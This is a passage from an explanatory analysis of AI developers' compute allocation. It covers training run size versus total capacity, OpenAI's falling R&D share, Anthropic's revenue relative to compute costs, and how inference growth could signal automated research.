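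A developer's largest training run can also shrink while its total capacity grows. OpenAI's computing capacity roughly quadrupled in 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released that August, used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released in February. One likely reason is that OpenAI got better results from more reinforcement learning on a smaller model than from another increase in pretraining. Forecasters who assume each new flagship uses all available capacity would have expected GPT-5 to use more compute than GPT-4.5.

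### Two readings of a growing inference share

OpenAI's R&D share fell from around 70% in 2024 to about half in 2025. When chips are scarce, a developer has to choose between answering more requests and running more experiments, so the fall may partly reflect chips moving from research to serving customers. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion on capital projects that year.

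But R&D capacity can grow even as its share of the total falls. If the 2024 split applied to OpenAI's 384,000 H100e at the end of that year, about 270,000 were for R&D. A year later, the R&D figure was about 870,000, more than three times as many. If OpenAI's total capacity tripled in 2026, R&D capacity would shrink only if its share fell below 17%.

Serving customers also helps to pay for those extra chips. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17 billion in a year. But how much this helps research depends on the price of compute. Sacra puts Anthropic's revenue at 2.08 times its compute expense in the second quarter and 1.72 times in the third. With the revenue figures, those ratios imply that compute costs grew by about 77% between the two quarters while revenue grew by 47%.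 Anthropic blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on short-term compute. Revenue from more customers may therefore not immediately leave more money for research.

Developers can also use inference for research, by running already trained models as agents that write code, run experiments and analyze the results. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. If developers assigned 1% of them to AI research, those 330,000 to 1.7 million agents might speed up progress even if the largest training run stayed the same size.

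Total R&D compute, including internal inference, is more useful for forecasting than the inference share. If inference and revenue grow together, most of the extra inference is probably for paying customers. If inference grows much faster than revenue, the developer may be using more of it for research, but may also have cut prices or gained many free users. Anthropic's price cuts and discounts alone reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, so even a clear gap in growth would be weak evidence of automated research.
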